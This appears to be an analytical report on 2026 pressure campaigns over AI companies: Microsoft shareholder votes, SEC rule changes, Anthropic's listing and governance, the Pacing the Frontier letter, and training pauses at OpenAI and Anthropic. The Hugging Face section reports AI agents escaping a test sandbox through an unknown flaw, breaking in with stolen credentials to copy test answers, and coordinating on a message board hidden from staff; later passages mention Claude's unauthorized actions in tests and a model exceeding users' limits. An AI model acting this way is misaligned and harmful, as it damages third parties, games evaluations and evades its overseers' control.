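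Campaigners have reason to quote the adjusted figure and companies the official one. The adjusted figure is the better guide to outside investors' opinion, but it may overstate how much they would insist on if their votes decided the outcome. A fund manager who knows the founder will defeat a proposal can vote for it in protest without facing the consequences of its passing. This may partly explain why the request about AI misinformation did so much better at Meta than at Microsoft.

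### What the proposals have produced

Microsoft has previously acted on a shareholder vote about sexual harassment. In 2021 about 80 per cent of the votes cast supported Arjuna Capital's request for a report on how well the company dealt with it. Microsoft adopted plans to publish the annual figures on complaints that it already shared with its staff, Euronews (2021) reported. It later commissioned and released a review of its policies, according to GeekWire. No AI proposal at Microsoft has won half that support.

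The nearest equivalent on AI came in June 2026, when Microsoft published a summary of its second review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud and said it would tighten human rights checks on its work with national security agencies (*Microsoft verschärft Menschenrechtskontrollen nach Militär-Skandal* (2026)). The December 2025 proposal, which won more than a quarter of the votes, had asked for something similar. But Microsoft had already opened the review in August 2025, in response to the Guardian's reporting, and had promised to share its findings. The vote may have made it harder for Microsoft to publish nothing.

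In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the filers object that the summary does not explain the review's methods, set deadlines for the promised changes or address whether the military used the stored recordings to choose targets in Gaza. They count at least 635 active Microsoft subscriptions held by the Israeli military. They also cite a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". They argue that this may deter staff from reporting misuse, which would weaken the checks the proposal addresses. Employees had raised the same risks since 2024, so the investors were partly repeating the arguments of people Microsoft had dismissed.

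The filers submitted the proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. The group, led by a Catholic religious order, consists of 56 shareholders who together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, nearly four times the value held by the previous year's filers.

Every request in the table is for a report, so even complete success would mainly bring disclosure. Microsoft could publish all of the reports without dropping a customer or changing a model. Filers request reports partly because the rule lets companies exclude proposals about ordinary business. Later campaigners can still compare the reports with what journalists and employees find.

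### The case against these proposals

Microsoft's board opposed the 2024 proposals, arguing that the company already had programmes and safeguards in each area, GeekWire reported. If so, another report would cost money and give investors little new information. The argument is weakest on human rights, because Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of its technology did not find what the Guardian later exposed.

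Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, objects to social and environmental proposals in general. He argues that they usually win less support than other proposals, often concern matters that are not material to the business, and take up managers' time and the company's money. He adds that they come from both sides of politics. Microsoft's 2025 ballot supports him on some points, since two of the six shareholder proposals concerned censorship and neither won 1 per cent of the vote. But requests that win more than a quarter of the votes at one of the world's largest companies have substantial support.

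Supporters credit shareholder proposals with prompting valuable corporate governance reforms. Those reforms usually concern shareholders' own rights, such as how they elect directors, so they are weak evidence that proposals can change what a company builds or sells.

### The SEC withdraws

Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask SEC staff for a no-action letter, a statement that staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. These letters were not binding, but in practice they settled most disputes. In November 2025 the SEC stopped giving its own view for the coming season on all but one of the thirteen grounds for exclusion. A company could still get a letter of no objection by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and staff relied on that declaration alone.

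The remaining ground for exclusion was that state law does not let shareholders make the request. Atkins had said in October 2025 that he had "high confidence" staff would let companies omit advisory proposals on that ground if a lawyer's opinion supported them. Such exclusions could have removed almost every AI proposal from the ballot, but no company asked. The SEC ended the letters altogether on 14 August 2026, as its *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) sets out. Companies must still give notice at least 80 days before they file their final proxy papers, but a shareholder who disputes an exclusion now has little recourse except a lawsuit.

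On 16 September the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' governing documents. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) lists among its reasons that the rule exceeds the agency's authority, although a federal appeals court upheld that authority in 1947. A second change would let managers use a shareholder's proxy to vote against proposals raised at a meeting but left out of the company's proxy materials, unless that shareholder had opted out.

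As You Sow (2026), a group that files many such proposals, said the repeal would end 83 years of federal enforcement of shareholders' right to raise concerns about corporate risk. State rules could be much stricter. Ballotpedia News reported that investors could need as much as $1 million in shares to file under a new Texas law. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway, 2026). The commitment protects proposals for only a year or so at the company where votes on AI have been easiest to interpret.

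### Anthropic's share offering

Investors put pressure on Anthropic before it began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, while it still needed buyers for its shares. In mid-October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, whose office oversees public pension funds, urged the company to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about its governance, its safety and the pace of development. The offering could value Anthropic at $2 trillion (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic contacted Levine within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026), but went ahead with the listing. SOC Investment Group also wrote to urge caution.

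Anthropic's public filing on 26 October showed that new shareholders would have little say. Fortune reported that month that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, so the co-founders could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

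Founders normally lose votes as they sell or give away shares. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they can do so without losing control. Their majority ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it.

Anthropic's trust serves a similar purpose to OpenAI's nonprofit board. It lets directors put safety ahead of investors who want faster growth, but it also protects them from investors who want more caution. At Meta, nobody else can overrule Zuckerberg's view of a proposal, whereas Anthropic's trustees could choose directors who took one seriously. A shareholder vote would not oblige the trustees to do so.

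On 18 November, the day before trading began, officials of five Democratic-led states pressed Anthropic to explain how it reconciled going public with its warnings of catastrophic risk (Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026)). They wanted clearer plans for managing those risks and more accountability to shareholders. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly before the listing, which also drew street protests. The request came too late to change the terms of the listing, because Anthropic had published its voting structure more than three weeks earlier and was about to set the share price.

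Under the current rule, anyone who bought shares on the first day will have to hold them for at least a year before filing a proposal. If the SEC has abolished that rule by then, state law and Anthropic's governing documents will determine whether a proposal reaches the ballot. The founders will probably have the deciding vote on any change shareholders propose to those documents.

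## The campaign to slow AI development, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, the AI industry was arguing over the speed of AI development. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing the whole field. Officials and investors joined the argument that autumn when they questioned Anthropic's share offering. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held up work on a powerful model. Both companies had also lost control of some of their AI agents over the summer, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigners contributed to these delays.

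### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials to copy the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

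In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand. The agents had left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Altman said on a podcast that this was "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Semafor reported.

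In July 2026, after the breach, campaigners for a slowdown could point to a real attack, a named victim and the company responsible. The people who signed the 2023 pause letter were worried about harms that had not yet happened, and Pi and colleagues think this is one reason they won nothing.

### What the Pacing letter asked for

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, 1,134 people who worked at AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems design their own successors (recursive self-improvement), AI may advance too quickly for people to understand or control it. The signatories thought society might need to "buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop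 the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

The letter's signatories asked nothing of their employers and did not want any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A company could endorse their request and change nothing, so by the definition used for the other campaigns, the letter was hardly a pressure campaign against the companies. But John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment beside his signature that laboratories should start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved, according to CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

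The total reached 1,224 the next day and later 1,386. Mowshowitz quotes the best breakdown by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It is a count from the first evening that compares each company's signatures with the number of its employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
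| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the signatories worked in other parts of Google. At OpenAI, the share of employees who signed was about three times as large as for the February letter on military work. About a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) kept their names private, compared with about half of the early signatories in February, according to a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Employees had less to fear this time because their managers were signing too.

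Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide" between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to spread it widely.

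OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Google did not immediately answer CNN's request for comment, and Meta declined to comment. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg had already objected that discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling it tightly would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

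### Objections to the letter

Some critics doubted that the signatories meant it. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The signatories had already written that competition would put any company that slowed down alone at a disadvantage. But Sinofsky's point is a reasonable criticism of Amodei, who could have ordered a delay at Anthropic that week and instead asked Washington for help. He ordered a delay four months later.

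The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The request for an international effort was meant to address that problem, though nobody had shown that the two governments could verify each other's compliance. Others suspected established companies of seeking rules that would keep new competitors out.

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. He thought the signatories had been too timid, calling the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and complaining that it opened with AI's benefits. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and useful. A researcher could sign without believing that AI threatened human extinction, or that the time to slow down had come.

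On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios noted in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nearly half of the Pacing signatories worked for Anthropic and so, unlike the Maven petitioners, were not opposing their managers. The letter is therefore weak evidence of employee leverage, but it did show Washington that employees at rival companies shared the concern.

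### OpenAI pauses some training

OpenAI had started to slow down before the letter appeared. Immediately after the breach, it stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, and then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the paper was published.

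The company gave two reasons, the breach and an upcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the breach. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini points out that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards, and that the company had never before paused AI development over safety.

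Both reasons explain the pause better than the letter does. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and OpenAI's restrictions began before they published the letter. The letter may have influenced OpenAI's description of its decision, which used the signatories' word "pacing". OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its account lists the breach first among the developments that made the safeguards urgent.

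The pause also shows a safety framework restraining a company, even though complying took extra resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security limit, staff should stop the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But OpenAI judged for itself when it had done enough, and it kept training and testing Astra on a smaller scale. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

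Anthropic had also stopped some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed three incidents of its own in July, all during tests of Claude's hacking ability. In one, an outside tester had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests on unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work. By 1 September most of the training had resumed.

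### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for one another and attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

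He also answered the people who had wanted a pause in 2023. He argued that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, he argued, so researchers could learn from a delay. This is a reasonable argument about research, but the signatories of 2023 also wanted time to write safety rules and build an outside audit system, and governments could have used an earlier start on both.

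Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

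Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei left the second step to companies and governments jointly, partly because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so companies might need the government's permission to plan a slowdown together.

### Rivals agree in principle

Altman wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis also backed the call. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observed that the four biggest laboratories, which rarely agreed on anything, had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

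Campaigners had spent the past year asking these executives to promise a conditional pause. In September the executives issued statements instead, but nobody said how much slower development should be, when the slowdown would begin or who would check it. Public pressure was only one influence on them. Three days before Amodei's essay, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the view of Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no laboratory could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He had reached much the same conclusion as the campaigners, with better information about the risks than any protester had.

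OpenAI soon gave a practical sign that it was willing to wait. Just before its developer conference on 29 September, it held back its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT in October. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards for staying within users' limits and telling them clearly what it had done.

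No campaign had asked for that delay, and OpenAI had commercial reasons for it as well. An agent that exceeds its instructions could leak a corporate customer's data and expose OpenAI to lawsuits. OpenAI also still had a new product to sell. At the conference it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed almost as well as the delayed model on programming and computer use at a fifth of the price.

By November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, as Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline is the closest step to the international effort that the Pacing signatories wanted, although it cannot slow AI development. The letter may have contributed to these steps, but Altman had also been discussing the need for pacing directly with White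 House officials, and the breach gave both governments a reason to want a hotline.

### The MisAnthropic Statement and the listing

Anthropic's critics became more hostile as its share offering approached. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They wrote that the company had used "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The charge about its pledges fits Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

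The coalition was unusually broad and included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The leaders of PauseAI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI development should go faster. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and a co-founder of Musk's xAI also signed. Signatories with different views on whether AI was dangerous could agree that Anthropic should not profit from a reputation for caution.

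That breadth had a drawback, because the signatories made no specific demand of Anthropic. They called on readers to "reject" its attempt to gain power, and seemed to be addressing investors and the public. The timing made sense for that audience, since a company about to sell shares depends on its reputation. But the statement appeared only a day before trading began, and Anthropic still raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to Ortutay.

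On listing day more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. In July, less than four months earlier, he was listed among the Anthropic employees who had signed Pacing, which asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months.

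### Anthropic's reply to its critics

Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", in his essay of 30 November. He said this means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits have done so, he said, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

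He conceded part of the criticism, writing that the strategy works best for the company in the lead but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He said Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly, though it had sometimes given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He still thought that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever came to believe that it could not do so safely.

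Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic draws competitors into two races at once, towards better safety practices and towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, the bargain is a bad one. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place. This weakens the case for being first, although Amodei says the example then has less force.

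### The measures of 30 November

In the same essay, Amodei announced measures that Anthropic would take on its own. The most important concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and Nolan describe most of the changes. Eadicicco (2026) reports the pause in releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

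| Subject | What Anthropic is doing | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Next model | Starting pretraining in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment; later still if it is not satisfied | Anthropic decides when the work is good enough |
| New releases | Pausing the general release of new advanced models | Current models stay on sale |
| Research with new models | Waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable | An experiment; Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models |
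| Staff | Moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security, after dozens in earlier months | Most staff stay where they are |
| Outside evaluators | Giving them access like an employee's | They check and report, but Anthropic makes the decisions |

The delay to pretraining is the clearest operational change that anyone calling for a slowdown had seen. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would lose about half of that lead. The 14-day wait is much more modest. It is a sixth to a quarter as long as Amodei himself thinks appropriate, and the protesters on listing day had wanted a ban.

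The hundred people Anthropic transferred are also a small share of the company, about 2 per cent of the employees LinkedIn listed in July. But most came from the teams that train and run its models, and they include several senior leaders, so the transfer could have a disproportionately large effect on new models.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the delay was genuine. Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others thought an outright deception was unlikely because an employee would expose it, and another pointed to the transfer of researchers as a real sacrifice.

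Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading cannot show why, but the rise suggests that shareholders did not expect the delay to do much damage. That weakens the usual excuse that investors would punish a company for slowing down, and makes the measures look less like a sacrifice.

Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards a law he wants Congress to pass, which would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the law to shield companies from liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz, who doubts Anthropic's wider strategy, strongly agreed on both points.

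### Did pressure cause the delay?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic undertook the delay "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He did not credit the protesters, but executives have a motive not to credit protests for their decisions.

The delay only loosely matches the campaigners' demands. Stop The AI Race and PauseAI wanted all companies to stop, and the listing-day protesters wanted a ban on self-improvement. The measures are much closer to Amodei's own September proposals.

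The timing does not show whether the MisAnthropic Statement prompted Anthropic to delay pretraining. The company had planned to start in November and "recently" decided to wait, but it could have decided before or after the statement. Some of its other measures clearly began earlier. Anthropic had moved 150 engineers to security and related work by 1 September, and on 12 September it promised to admit outside evaluators, more than two months before its critics organised around the share offering.

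Several other causes may also explain the delay. The July incidents had shown that laboratories could lose control of their agents. Democrats were about to gain influence in Washington, where calls for restrictions on AI were growing, and a company that had already adopted some limits would be better placed to shape the law. The weekend before the essay, rumours spread that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them when it announced the delay, and some experts thought some of the claims were probably exaggerated, Nolan reported. If the rumours were true, the company would have an urgent reason to guard its weights before it trained a stronger model, and Amodei gave better protection for the weights as one of the delay's two aims.

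On this evidence, outside campaigners probably did not cause the delay, though they may have made it easier to announce. Pressure from Anthropic's own staff is a more plausible influence. Nearly one in ten employees had signed the Pacing letter, some safety researchers were leaving, and many people had joined because of the company's reputation for caution. Amodei's remarks about recruitment support this indirectly. If job candidates can change other companies' practices by explaining why they turned those companies down, Anthropic's candidates and departing researchers can presumably influence it the same way.

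### What evidence would show that pressure mattered

Knowing when Anthropic decided to delay would help most in identifying the cause. If internal records showed that it decided in September or October, the MisAnthropic Statement and the listing-day protest could be ruled out. If it decided in the last ten days of November, both would be serious candidates, especially if managers had discussed them.

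Figures on hiring and resignations could be used to test how much influence staff had. It would be strong evidence of that influence if more researchers had left or refused offers over safety and executives had then discussed the increase. Coxon and others who resigned could say what their managers told them.

Comparing companies could separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the technology. The MisAnthropic Statement was aimed at one company, while the breach and the rapid progress of AI worried all of them. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind delay their next models for similar reasons without a similar campaign, the pressure on Anthropic was probably unnecessary. OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence of this.

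Events in January will show whether the change lasts. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but it has not named a standard that outsiders could check. The embedded evaluators could report whether the company met its own goals before it started, and whether it used the six weeks for safety work or for training something else.
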